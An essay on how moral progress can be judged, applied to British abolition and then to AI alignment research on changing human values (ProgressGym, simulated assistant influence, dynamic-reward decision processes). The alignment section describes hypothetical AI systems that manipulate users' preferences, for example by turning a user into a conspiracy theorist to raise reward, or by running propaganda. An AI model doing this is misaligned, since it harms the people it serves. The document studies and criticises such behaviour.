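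Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in the critical theory tradition, relies on process much more heavily. She thinks we find out what is good by understanding progress, not the other way around. Suppose a farming society often goes hungry because of drought but never builds granaries. Its deeper problem is that something in its institutions or beliefs stops it from learning. For Jaeggi, progress is a learning process that overcomes such blockages, and regression is learning that has become blocked. Someone who woke up able to fly would have a new ability but would not have made progress at flying, because they would have learned nothing.

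Alasdair MacIntyre and Charles Taylor look instead at how one outlook replaces another. MacIntyre argues in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* (1977) that people whose beliefs have collapsed need a new story about themselves that explains both why their old beliefs made sense and how those beliefs misled them so badly. One of his examples is a man who thinks his employers value him highly until they suddenly fire him.

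Taylor's *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989) develops this into an asymmetry test. A move from outlook X to outlook Y is a gain if people who hold Y can explain where X went wrong, and no equally plausible account makes the reverse move a gain. Philosophers who followed Aristotle thought a moving object needs something to keep it moving, so they searched in vain for whatever pushes a cannonball after it leaves the cannon. Physicists who thought motion continues by itself could explain both the cannonball's flight and why the Aristotelians had been stuck. The Aristotelians had no comparable explanation of the new physics and its success.

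The test shows only that Y is better than X, not that Y is true. Taylor adds that we can sometimes see directly that a change removed a confusion. In one of his examples, a boy named Pete screams at his parents and treats his younger siblings with contempt because he half-consciously believes that the eldest deserves more. Once he notices this belief, he can't accept it, and he counts the change as moral growth.

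### Applying the accounts to British abolition

According to Albersmeier's *The Concept of Moral Progress* (2022), philosophers cite the abolition of slavery in Britain and the United States more often than any other example of moral progress. British campaigners formed an abolition committee in 1787, according to a chronology by the Sentience Institute. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes how pamphlets, poems and sermons then spread across the country, petitions flooded Parliament, and people of different classes and churches boycotted slave-grown sugar. In its account, a conservative backlash against the French Revolution stalled the campaign until activists at home and resistance by enslaved people revived it. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery itself in 1833.

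If a value state records only what the law allowed, this trajectory has three states: both the slave trade and slavery were legal, only slavery was legal, and neither was legal. Researchers could add yearly counts of petitions or the share of pamphlets that condemned slavery. Applying the accounts above would require much more information than this.

| What makes a change progress | What we would need to know about abolition | Would a series of value states contain it? |
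|---|---|---|
| It solves a problem in a way that everyone affected can tolerate | Whether enslaved people had a say, and what they thought of the outcome | No |
| People without power challenge the biases of the powerful, and correct them | Who challenged the slaveholders' beliefs, and whether this is why opinion changed | Only the change in opinion |
| People exercise their moral capacities in good conditions for judgment | What legislators and petitioners knew, and whether they acted for moral reasons | No |
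| The society overcomes blockages to learning | What had stopped Britain from responding to slavery earlier, and whether it then learned more easily | At most indirectly, in later changes |
| The new outlook explains the old one's errors, and not the reverse | What each side argued, and how each explained the other's beliefs | Only if value states include reasons |

Historians have some of this evidence, and it is mixed. Enslaved people influenced the outcome by resisting, but they had no vote, and in 1833 Parliament compensated the slaveholders rather than the people they had enslaved. Kitcher treats abolition as a clear case of progress but thinks it could have been faster and more thorough if people had followed his method.

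The evidence on coercion is also less favorable than it can seem. Buchanan and Powell say that Britain abolished slavery in its empire without bloodshed, unlike the United States, where around 700,000 combatants died in the Civil War. But colonial authorities in Jamaica killed several hundred enslaved people while suppressing a revolt in 1831 and 1832. Buchanan and Powell also suggest that as peaceful reform becomes easier, people might reasonably come to count a change as progress only if it came about without serious moral harm. By that standard, whether abolition counted as progress would depend on these deaths, which lists of laws or opinions don't record.

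People's reasons are harder to recover. *Making Sense of Moral Change* reports that the historian Christopher Brown argues the British campaign against slavery began when it did because of the American Revolution and its aftermath. If some Britons joined mainly to restore their country's reputation after losing a war, it is doubtful that they had learned anything about slavery. Private letters might help to show how common this motive was, but a count of petitions would not, because a signature doesn't show the signer's motive.

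The asymmetry test works fairly well here. Abolitionists could explain why planters thought enslaved people incapable of living in freedom. The planters profited from the belief, and slavery gave them apparent evidence for it. As Buchanan and Powell point out about discrimination in general, a society that denies people an education will see little evidence of what they could do if educated. Planters could also explain the abolitionists' view, perhaps by saying that abolitionists were sentimental and had never seen a plantation. But these explanations depend partly on facts about enslaved people's abilities and living conditions, and those facts support the abolitionists' explanation.

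Another opponent of abolition might accept all these facts and still believe that some people ought to serve others. This belief would not depend on a mistake about enslaved people's abilities, so without a premise about equality, it is hard to say what error abolition corrected.

Anderson's experiments raise a similar difficulty. After emancipation, societies such as Haiti, Jamaica and the United States tried systems of free labor, and freed people's struggles over the terms helped shape what others understood freedom to mean. Suppose sugar output fell because freed people preferred to farm their own land. A planter would call the experiment a failure, but the new farmers would call it a success. We can include the farmers' judgment in the record, but we still have to decide how much weight it deserves.

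### Two fair procedures can disagree

Judging progress by how values change still depends on normative assumptions. Preferring open discussion to indoctrination assumes that discussion is a more trustworthy guide to which values are better. Someone who trusts scripture more than discussion could call a change in the law progress because it brought the law closer to scripture, even if a king imposed it.

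Jaeggi relies on the idea of learning because she hopes to avoid assuming any particular view of the good. But a colony that studies its slave revolts and reorganizes its patrols has also learned from a crisis. She would presumably reply that the colony blocks out what enslaved people experience. That seems right, but blocking it out is a failure to learn only if their experience ought to matter to the colony, and the slaveholders would deny that it should.

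Requiring a discussion to include everyone affected doesn't settle who is affected. Taylor mentions that each side in the dispute over abortion thinks its starting point is self-evident. Whether an otherwise fair debate among adults leaves out the party with the most at stake depends on whether a fetus is a person. Kitcher can't settle the matter by saying that a fetus is unable to take part, because he wants the conversation to represent future generations, who can't take part either.

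Even people who agree on whom to include can choose defensible procedures that approve opposite changes. Suppose that 100 villagers discuss whether shops may open on the day of rest. Everyone knows the facts, and nobody threatens anybody. Sixty slightly prefer the shops to open, and 40 care three times as much about keeping them closed. A majority vote would approve a change from closed to open, by 60 to 40. If we instead weight each view by how much the person cares, closing wins by 120 to 60, so we would approve a change from open to closed.

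Majority voting can also lead a society back to where it started, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equal-sized groups rank three possible marriage laws.

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | A | B | C |
| Merchants | B | C | A |
| Clergy | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The society could therefore move from C to B to A and back to C, with a two-thirds majority approving each step. If majority approval after a fair discussion makes a change progress, all three changes count as progress, even though the society ends up where it began. Jaeggi could object that nobody learned anything along the way, which shows that she requires more than approval.

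Kitcher wants an outcome that all participants can tolerate, which would rule out some of these moves. But then anyone stubborn enough could veto reform, and slaveholders were among the people affected by abolition. Kitcher could answer that a slaveholder who really took the perspective of the people he enslaved would stop objecting. That may be true, but the result would then depend on what we require of the participants as well as on whom we include.

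The asymmetry test also leaves room for disagreement, and two of its best-known supporters seem to draw different lessons from the same period. In the eighteenth century, crowds watched executioners torture a man to death for a crime that people regarded as parricide. Taylor suggests such punishments made sense to people who thought a horrible crime disturbed the order of the universe and only an equally horrible punishment could restore it. When they gave up this picture, little remained to outweigh the badness of pain, which they had always recognized. Taylor therefore thinks we can defend the modern aversion to cruelty as a gain. But MacIntyre, from whom he took the test, thinks the Enlightenment left Western morality incoherent.

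They could both be right, since a society can become kinder and more confused at the same time. But to judge whether the change was progress overall, someone would have to weigh the kindness against the confusion, and the test provides no way to do that.

Philosophers also judge processes partly by their results. Most of them treat abolition as a clear case of progress, and few would accept a theory that classed it as regress. If a newly discovered archive showed that bribery got the 1833 act through Parliament, almost everyone would still consider ending slavery an improvement. Buchanan and Powell can call such a case a change for the better but not moral progress in the strong sense. The distinction is useful, but calling a change "for the better" requires comparing outcomes, so they still need a ranking of at least some states.

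### Are norms of inquiry different?

A defender of these accounts could grant that they rest on normative assumptions but argue that the assumptions are unusually safe. People who disagree about divorce or scripture mostly agree that one should know the facts, avoid contradicting oneself and listen to the other side.

These norms can rule out some moral arguments. The Blog of the APA discusses the argument that homosexuality is wrong because it is unnatural. The factual premise is false in any ordinary sense of "natural", because homosexual behavior is common in other species. The moral premise, that unnatural things are wrong, implies that dental anesthesia is wrong. Anyone who accepts ordinary standards of argument should therefore reject this argument, though they may still think that homosexuality is wrong for some other reason.

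The philosopher Nicholas Smyth uses norms of inquiry to defend freedom of choice, equal opportunity and tolerance as a set. Support for these values is higher where people have material security, education and good access to information from their fellow citizens. These conditions predict support better than a society's region or main religious tradition does. Smyth asks why insecurity, ignorance and isolation should produce better moral judgment when nobody expects them to produce better mathematics or science.

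This argument doesn't assume that tolerance is good, which is a strength. But like Sinhababu's argument about reliable ways of forming beliefs, it assumes that what works for other subjects also works for morality. Security and education also change what people need from one another, not only what they know. A woman with a salary and a pension depends less on her relatives than her grandmother did. If she cares less about family duty, she may have recognized it as an old prejudice, or she may need it less.

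Other philosophers argue that some norms are unavoidable. Jürgen Habermas and Karl-Otto Apel held that anyone who tries to convince others by argument already assumes that reasons rather than threats should decide the matter, and that anyone with something relevant to say may say it. Anyone who argued against these norms would have to rely on them.

Taylor makes a related claim about moral beliefs. He observes that even the Nazis did not openly reject the prohibition on killing human beings. They made excuses, such as that their victims were not fully human or posed a mortal danger, and such excuses do not hold up under clear thinking. For Taylor, a commitment has moral weight if we cannot understand ourselves clearly without acknowledging it. Being unable to stop wanting something is not enough, since a hopeless addiction to smoking wouldn't show that anyone ought to smoke.

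Arguments of this kind partly succeed, because a person who accepts a standard has a reason to accept its consequences. Suppose a man opposes votes for women because he thinks them incapable of serious study. Once universities admit women and they do well, his argument has failed by his own standard. Buchanan and Powell's point about discrimination helps explain why he found it convincing before. If records showed that many opponents of women's suffrage gave this reason and changed their minds when the evidence changed, we could say they had corrected a mistake, without first deciding whether women ought to vote.

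Norms of argument are less help in deciding who deserves a hearing. Members of Parliament could have debated slavery for decades, honestly and without threats, while believing that they owed explanations only to one another. The claim that they also owed enslaved people a hearing goes beyond what arguing with fellow members committed them to, and it is close to the moral equality that abolitionists were fighting for.

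Buchanan and Powell accept a similar circularity in judging human rights. They argue that people can best judge whether the spread of human rights is progress if they live in societies that already respect those rights well enough. A good factual reason for this is that only such societies let everyone show what they can do. But a traditionalist who thinks individual rights have weakened people's sense of duty will say these societies are the worst place to look for an impartial judge.

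An assumption could still be false even if everyone who argues has to make it. This may not matter much among people who do argue, since none of them can reject it. But Taylor concedes that some cultures may differ too much for any argument between them to succeed. He says we have almost no understanding of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs, and that nothing guarantees in advance that relativism is false.

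Good processes may also lead societies in different directions. Kitcher accepts that two ethical traditions could each keep making progress indefinitely without anyone ever being able to combine their achievements. In *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, Sodoma sees this as an advantage of accounts like Kitcher's, because European thinkers who expected all progress to lead to one destination tended to assume that Europe was closest to it, which helped excuse colonial rule.

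This advantage comes with a drawback, as attitudes to homosexuality illustrate. In a 2020 Pew survey cited by the Blog of the APA, 94 percent of Swedes but only 7 percent of Nigerians said that society should accept homosexuality. Gay Nigerians face prison and mob violence, so Nigerian opinion has hardly formed under conditions that Kitcher would approve of. Suppose that gay Nigerians could speak freely, that everyone was well informed, and that after long discussion Nigeria became less accepting while Sweden became more so. If the process alone makes a change progress, both countries have made progress, and a third country can't use this standard to decide which of them to follow.

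## What have AI methods that learn from changing values assumed?

AI developers usually train a system on what people prefer at one point in time. When those preferences change, developers have to decide whether the system should change too. Some researchers have tried to learn the direction of improvement from history, others have simulated societies whose values change, and others have proposed rules for how much an AI system may influence what people want. In each case, the view of which changes count as improvements came from the researchers rather than from the data.

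### Later centuries as the standard

Qiu and colleagues introduced the term "progress alignment" in ProgressGym. They worry that AI systems trained on today's preferences will entrench today's moral mistakes, and they want systems that learn how values improved in the past and continue that improvement.

Their record is 38 gigabytes of text, nearly all in English, from between 1221 and 2022. They trained a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3 on each century's texts, which gave them 18 models. They describe a model's values by its answers to about 5,100 questions. One is whether a student who missed an assignment should accept the situation or tell the professor about a family tragedy that never happened. They convert the answers into the 19 numbers that make up a value state.

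An AI system then goes through the centuries in order, learning from the preferences of each century's model. In the first task, PG-Follow, it scores points for staying close to the current century's values, and in PG-Predict for coming close to those of later centuries. In PG-Coevolve, the simulated humans also learn from the AI system, and the score depends on how close the humans' values come to those of later centuries.

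Let $\theta_n$ be the AI system's values after it has seen century $n$, and let $s_k$ be the values of the model for century $k$. Qiu and colleagues measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers are proportional and lower the more their proportions differ. The score for PG-Predict is

$$U = \sum_{n}\sum_{m}\max_{k \ge m}\ \cos(s_k, \theta_n).$$

For each century $m$, the formula takes the system's best match among that century and all later ones. Later centuries are eligible more often, and the last is eligible every time, so a system scores highest by resembling the last century.

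An invented example with three centuries shows how much their order matters. Suppose neighboring centuries have a similarity of 0.8 and the first and third have a similarity of 0.4. The table gives the score for one round.

| The AI system's values | Centuries in true order | Centuries in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Those of the first century | 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Those of the second century | 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8 | 1 + 1 + 0.8 = 2.8 |
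| Those of the third century | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 |

The two columns describe the same three sets of values with different dates. Whichever set comes last gets the highest score.

Qiu and colleagues call their approach value-neutral, "without *a priori* assumptions on the direction of moral progress". This is fair in that they don't assume religion should decline or liberty should grow. But the score still relies on the linking assumption that later values tend to be better.

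The questionnaire is not quite neutral either. According to its formal definition, only the "progressively-inclined" answer to each question counts toward a model's 19 numbers. One question asks whether being a team player is more important than expressing oneself, and someone had to decide which answer was progressive. These labels don't set the direction of the score, because a model earns points for being nearer to later centuries whichever answer counts.

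The formula would also give full marks in every round to a system with twenty-first-century values, even before the system had seen any century after the thirteenth. A system with better values than ours would lose points, although Qiu and colleagues built ProgressGym to address moral mistakes we are still making. They could reply that forecasters always test their methods on the past before using them on the future. That is a good reason to use the score to test forecasting, but not to measure progress.

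### Extending the trend

Qiu and colleagues forecast values by fitting a polynomial to past answers and extending it. Suppose a question has two possible answers, coded +1 and −1, and let $\omega_n$ be the answer that century $n$'s model gives. Let $\nabla\omega_n = \omega_n - \omega_{n-1}$ be the change since the previous century, $\nabla^2$ the change in that change, and so on.

They state the rule in two ways that do not agree. The main text and the step-by-step instructions in the appendix set $\nabla^M = 0$ for an extrapolation of order $M$. With $M = 1$, this means that nothing changes, so the forecast would just repeat the current answer. But their theorem describes a polynomial of degree $M$ through the latest $M+1$ centuries, which requires

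$$\nabla^{M+1}\,\tilde\omega = 0,$$

where $\tilde\omega$ is the extended series of answers. The theorem's version is probably the intended one, because they treat following current values as extrapolation of order zero.

They tried a first-order forecast one century ahead and a second-order forecast two centuries ahead. By the theorem's version, these are

$$\tilde\omega_{n+1} = 2\omega_n - \omega_{n-1}, \qquad \tilde\omega_{n+2} = 6\omega_n - 8\omega_{n-1} + 3\omega_{n-2}.$$

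A forecast can be larger than 1, which means a stronger preference. Training then uses that example several times, up to five.

| Answers in the last three centuries | First-order forecast | Second-order forecast |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +3 | +11 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | −5 |

The last row is a problem for the second-order rule. If +1 means condemning slavery, this society came to condemn slavery and still condemned it a century later. The rule forecasts that the society will strongly favor slavery within two more centuries, because under this rule a curve that rises and then levels off turns down next.

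Qiu and colleagues tested each approach with two standard training methods. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to predict what people prefer, then trains the system to produce outputs that the model rates highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the system directly on people's choices. DPO usually did better, and the table gives its scores. For the first two tasks, the scores are from the version in which each round of training builds on the last.

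| Approach | PG-Follow (maximum 8) | PG-Predict (maximum 45) | PG-Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow current values | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| First-order forecast | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Second-order forecast | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

(The maximum of 45 is the one that Qiu and colleagues give. The printed formula allows more, but 45 would be right if each round counted only the current and later centuries.)

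The approach that makes no forecast scored best on the forecasting task. The order was different with RLHF, where the second-order forecast scored 29.49 and the better version of following current values scored 23.25. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and far from conclusive.

The differences may be small partly because the models' values are so alike. On questions about moral foundations, such as care and fairness, the models stayed very similar across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but they also acknowledge that their training may not have instilled historical values very well. Every model started as Llama 3, which was already trained on modern text, and another modern language model had cleaned the old documents and put them into modern English.

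They acknowledge other limitations. The texts represent few cultures, and the mix of sources changes from century to century. More fundamentally, extending a trend cannot produce a new moral concept, and they think new concepts have been a major force in moral progress. For example, fitting a polynomial to medieval answers about kings and subjects would not have produced the idea of human rights.

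### An optimum given from outside

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind also judge values by their distance from a moving target, but they simulate the target instead of taking it from history. They ask what would happen if everyone had a personal AI assistant that had learned their past values.

In their standard simulation, 1,000 people each have an assistant, and a list of 60 numbers represents each person's values. Let $V$ be a person's values, $M$ the assistant's picture of them, and $E$ the "optimal" values for current social conditions. Leaving out random fluctuations and the influence of friends, each step changes $V$ and $M$ by

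$$\Delta V = w\,(E - V) + \alpha\,(M - V), \qquad \Delta M = \lambda\,(V - M).$$

A person learns from experience at rate $w$, which moves them toward the optimum. The assistant updates its model of the person at rate $\lambda$ and pulls them toward that model with strength $\alpha$, for example by giving advice that suits who they used to be.

Now suppose that the optimum moves at a steady speed $v$. Once the system settles down, people's values must move at speed $v$ too, and the assistant's picture trails behind them by $v/\lambda$. The assistant therefore pulls people back by $\alpha v/\lambda$ per step. To keep up, their own learning has to make up for this pull as well as covering the distance $v$. The distance between people's values and the optimum is then

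$$\text{lag} = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

With the standard settings of $w = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, and an optimum that moves 0.002 per step, people the assistant does not influence lag behind the optimum by 0.04. An influence of $\alpha = 0.1$ doubles the lag to 0.08, and $\alpha = 0.5$ raises it to 0.24. Tomašev and colleagues prove that any increase in $\alpha$ increases the total error, so in this model the best constant level of influence is as close to zero as possible. Strong influence also slows recovery after the optimum jumps.

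The proof is sound, but its result depends heavily on the set-up, in which people can sense where the optimum is and assistants know only what people used to value. Such assistants can only hold people back. If assistants had information about the optimum that people lacked, giving them more influence might help.

The model can therefore show how fast people would adapt to new conditions and how assistants with outdated information would slow them down, but not whether adapting would be good. Under a new dictatorship, for instance, the values that bring success might include a readiness to inform on one's neighbors. In the example above, people whose assistants had an influence of 0.5 would trail the change by 0.24 instead of 0.04, and the extra lag would protect them. Tomašev and colleagues mention the erosion of human rights as a possible harmful shift and write that their model "does not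 distinguish between adaptive and harmful drift."

Their language is less careful elsewhere. In one extension, the optimum partly follows what people already believe, as when institutions respond to public opinion. If outside forces alone would move it at speed $v_0$, and institutions respond at rate $\kappa$, it settles at a speed of

$$\frac{v_0}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

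With $\kappa = 0.05$, this speed is half of $v_0$ when assistants have no influence and a third of $v_0$ when $\alpha = 0.1$. Tomašev and colleagues call it the "rate of societal progress". But the same equation would also describe people becoming more willing to inform on their neighbors, so a higher speed need not mean more progress.

Tomašev and colleagues propose *adaptive alignment*, in which an assistant's influence weakens as the person gets further from the optimum. Building this would require knowing where the optimum is, and they accept that real systems would need substitute signals. Income or satisfaction might indicate which values currently work well for people, but using either to decide which values are better would be a normative assumption.

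### Which self should judge?

Without an agreed optimum, one might ask people themselves to judge, though a person may give different answers before and after their preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget that and order fast food.

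The *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* extends a standard model from reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, to study such cases. A Markov decision process consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available to a system, the probabilities that actions lead to new states, and a fixed reward for what happens. In the dynamic version, the reward also depends on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which can change over time and which the system's actions can influence.

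The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he did, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences. A system that maximizes the total score will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead.

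Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no course of action is best by every set of preferences that the person could come to have. To say what the system should do, somebody then has to decide whose evaluation counts. Let $x_t$ be what happens at step $t$, let $\theta_0$ be the person's first state of mind, $\theta_t$ the one at that step and $\theta_H$ the last. Three natural objectives differ only in a subscript:

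$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(x_t), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(x_t), \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(x_t).$$

They compare these with five others.

| Objective | Who judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can lock in the original preferences |
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Any influence is fine if the person approves of it afterwards |
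| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system cannot help them improve on that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the system leaves their preferences to develop as they would have without it | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still favor influence, as with clickbait |
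| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer picks | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD allows the system to act only if every possible version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one for which no other policy would be rated higher by some versions without being rated lower by others.

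A system that judges by people's original preferences can push them into lives they later regret, even though it seems to have no reason to change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, the system helps a man achieve his greatest ambition, to become a poet, but he hates it and wishes he had never chosen that life. Planning further ahead discourages clickbait, which erodes users' trust in a website over time, but it makes converting Bob more attractive.

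Carroll and colleagues think their model could also represent a society's collective preferences. In a society that supports slavery but could come to oppose it, an adviser that served the society's initial preferences would defend slavery. One that served its final preferences could support abolition, but it could equally run a propaganda campaign that left everyone content with slavery. ParetoUD would forbid the adviser from bringing about abolition, because abolition is worse than doing nothing according to the society's current values. PG-Predict resembles the final reward, since it evaluates a system's values in every century by those that came later.

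We cannot tell from the mathematics alone which objective is right. Suppose the system offers Bob therapy instead of conspiracy theories. He dislikes the idea at first, but after one session he is glad of it and wants to continue. The numbers could be the same as before, yet many people would now want the system to influence him. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story in this way can reverse people's judgment, and conclude that the right objective may be "unidentifiable from its formal structure alone".

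They also assume that the system has complete information about everyone's preferences and how these would change. This assumption avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of inferring preferences from behavior, but the system must still choose between Bob's two selves.

### Considered change or noise?

One answer is to count only the changes that people make on reflection. The changes from Bob's therapy might pass this test, but his conversion to conspiracy theories might not. *Moral Change or Noise?* examined whether researchers can tell such changes apart in practice.

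Participants in the study chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions over as much as two weeks, making 60 choices in each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the details in a new order so that people would not recognize them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

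When participants faced the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when the choice was hard for them and when they took more features into account. The researchers also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, though the relationship was weak (a correlation of −0.12).

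Because some comparisons appeared twice in a session, choices can reveal part of what happened. Suppose someone picks the first patient with probability $p_1$ in one session and $p_2$ in another, and each answer is independent of the others. Two answers from the same session will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that session's probability. Two answers from different sessions will differ more often if the person has changed, and the excess over the average within sessions is

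$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) - \left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right] = (p_1 - p_2)^2.$$

If the probability of giving a particular answer falls from 0.9 in one session to 0.6 in the next, two answers to the same question differ an average of 33 percent of the time within sessions and 42 percent of the time between them. With enough repetitions, researchers could therefore distinguish random variation from a lasting shift.

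About half of the participants came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case an AI system should probably learn from their earlier choices. Or they may have been working out what mattered to them, in which case it should learn from the later ones. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the choices alone can't show whether the shift came from better thinking. Participants who kept using many features were equally hard to interpret, because they may not have made up their minds yet or may have been weighing each case carefully.

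One type of model made errors about 16 percentage points more often for the least stable participants than for the most stable. If their instability was noise, more data might help average it out, but if they were changing their minds, older data would cause more errors.

The researchers recommend asking people for their reasons as well. Their study spanned only days and used hypothetical patients. Historians who want to know whether values changed over several centuries because of reflection, fatigue or fashion cannot question anyone or ask them to repeat a choice.

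### Rules for influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that AI systems will change what people want whether or not anyone intends it. They therefore propose limits on how a system may change those wants. Within these limits, they say the system should pursue the person's true well-being, which it has to estimate from behavior, feedback and conversation.

The first limit, *inner coherence*, restricts how much conflict a system may create between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. *Reflective endorsement* requires that the person not regret the outcome too much at the end. *Bounded influence* restricts how far and how fast preferences may move from where they would have gone under some baseline. Under *epistemic integrity*, a system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, at least where those beliefs affect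 what they want. *Empowerment* requires a system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

Not all of these limits would protect Bob. Reflective endorsement doesn't, because once he is a conspiracy theorist he will be glad that the system converted him. Inner coherence may not either, since a conspiracy theorist's wants and values can fit together perfectly. Epistemic integrity does protect him if the theories are false, and it requires no judgment about which preferences are better. It still rests on the normative assumption that people choose better when they have their facts right, but few would dispute this. Kanwal and Tran apply epistemic integrity only to factual errors, so it would not settle a disagreement about divorce between two well-informed people.

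Whether an AI system's influence counts as bounded depends on the baseline. A teaching system that gives a student a lifelong love of mathematics may have exceeded its limit if the baseline is no intervention, but it has not if the baseline is a good human tutor. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline varies with culture and context.

They also concede that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, because intervention may be needed. They write that a model that includes changing preferences leaves open what a system should do "without further normative commitments about which changes should count as improvements." In a society where most people supported slavery, a persuasive abolitionist chatbot could count as excessive influence under the no-intervention baseline. It might not if the baseline were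 what people would believe after free discussion with the enslaved, but choosing that baseline would be a normative assumption.

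## How much can be identified from weak assumptions stated openly?

Suppose that 60 percent of the people a pollster contacts agree to answer, and that 70 percent of those who answer accept divorce. The pollster knows nothing about the people who refused. The share of everyone contacted who accept divorce could be anywhere from $0.6 \times 70 = 42$ percent, if none of those who refused accept it, to 82 percent, if all of them do. A larger poll with the same response rate would not narrow this range. Most pollsters would report 70 percent, which is correct if refusing to answer is unrelated to views on divorce.

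Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends reporting the range first. Researchers who use partial identification start with what the data imply under assumptions few people would dispute. They then add stronger assumptions one at a time and show how much each narrows the range. If the pollster assumes that people who refuse are no more accepting than people who answer, the range narrows to between 42 and 70 percent. If the pollster assumes that the two groups are equally accepting, it narrows to a single number, but fewer people will believe that assumption. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

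Writers on moral progress often start from strong assumptions. A writer who assumes that liberal values are right finds centuries of progress where one who assumes that traditional values are right finds decline. Manski calls the same pattern in policy research "dueling certitudes". People who disagree about much else can still accept weak assumptions, and so can accept what follows from them.

The usual complaint is that the resulting ranges are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose an early calculation of this kind for missing survey answers, came to agree. Manski replies that if the range is wide, researchers should admit they can't draw the conclusion they hoped for.

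### One anchor judgment

In the invented society with two traits, acceptance of divorce rose at every step while the sense of duty to aging parents fell. Assume that the worth of a value state is a weighted sum of the two traits, that both traits are good, and that the weights sum to 1. Let $w$ be the weight on supporting parents, which leaves $1-w$ for accepting divorce. The first step then changes the score by

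$$15(1-w) - 5w = 15 - 20w,$$

which is positive if $w$ is below 3/4. The table gives the same calculation for all three steps.

| Step | Accept divorce | Support parents | Change in score | Progress if $w$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +15 | −5 | $15 - 20w$ | below 3/4 |
| Second | +20 | −5 | $20 - 25w$ | below 4/5 |
| Third | +5 | −10 | $5 - 15w$ | below 1/3 |

Assuming that both traits are good rules out the mirror criterion, which gives both negative weights. But it doesn't show whether any given step is progress, since $w$ can still be anything between 0 and 1.

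If we also accept the anchor judgment that the first step was progress, then $w$ is below 3/4, so the second step must have been progress too. The third step is still undetermined, because it was progress if $w$ is below 1/3 and a decline if $w$ is between 1/3 and 3/4.

We can reach the same verdicts without calculating any weights. In the second step, the society lost as much sense of duty as in the first but gained five points more acceptance. Anyone who thinks the first exchange was worthwhile, and that acceptance is good, must think the second was worthwhile too. In the third step, the society lost twice as much sense of duty for a third of the gain, so approving of the earlier exchanges doesn't commit anyone to a view about this one.

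Decision analysts use a similar test when they know only some of a person's preferences. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) applies this method, called *robust ordinal regression*, which considers every scoring rule compatible with what the person has said. One option is "necessarily" preferred to another if it is at least as good under all of these rules, and "possibly" preferred if this holds under at least one. Given the anchor, the second step was necessarily progress, while the third was possibly progress and possibly decline.

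Anchors can also contradict each other. Someone who judges that the first step was progress and the second a decline needs a $w$ that is both below 3/4 and above 4/5. No such number exists, so they have to give up one of the judgments or the weighted sum. Observation can't establish an anchor judgment, but comparing several can show that at least one of them, or the weighted sum, is wrong.

It may be reasonable to replace the weighted sum with the weaker assumption that preferences are *convex*, which roughly means that a blend of two states is never worse than the worse of the two. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) counts a comparison as identified only if it holds under every convex preference that extends the known comparisons. The anchor then no longer determines whether the second step was progress. Suppose someone thinks that once 35 percent of people accept divorce, people who need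 a divorce can get one without disgrace, and that further acceptance adds almost nothing. If they otherwise count a point of each trait equally, the first three surveys score about 80, 90 and 85, so the first step was progress and the second a decline. Anyone who reports that the second step was progress should therefore list the weighted sum among their assumptions, next to the anchor.

### What anchors leave open

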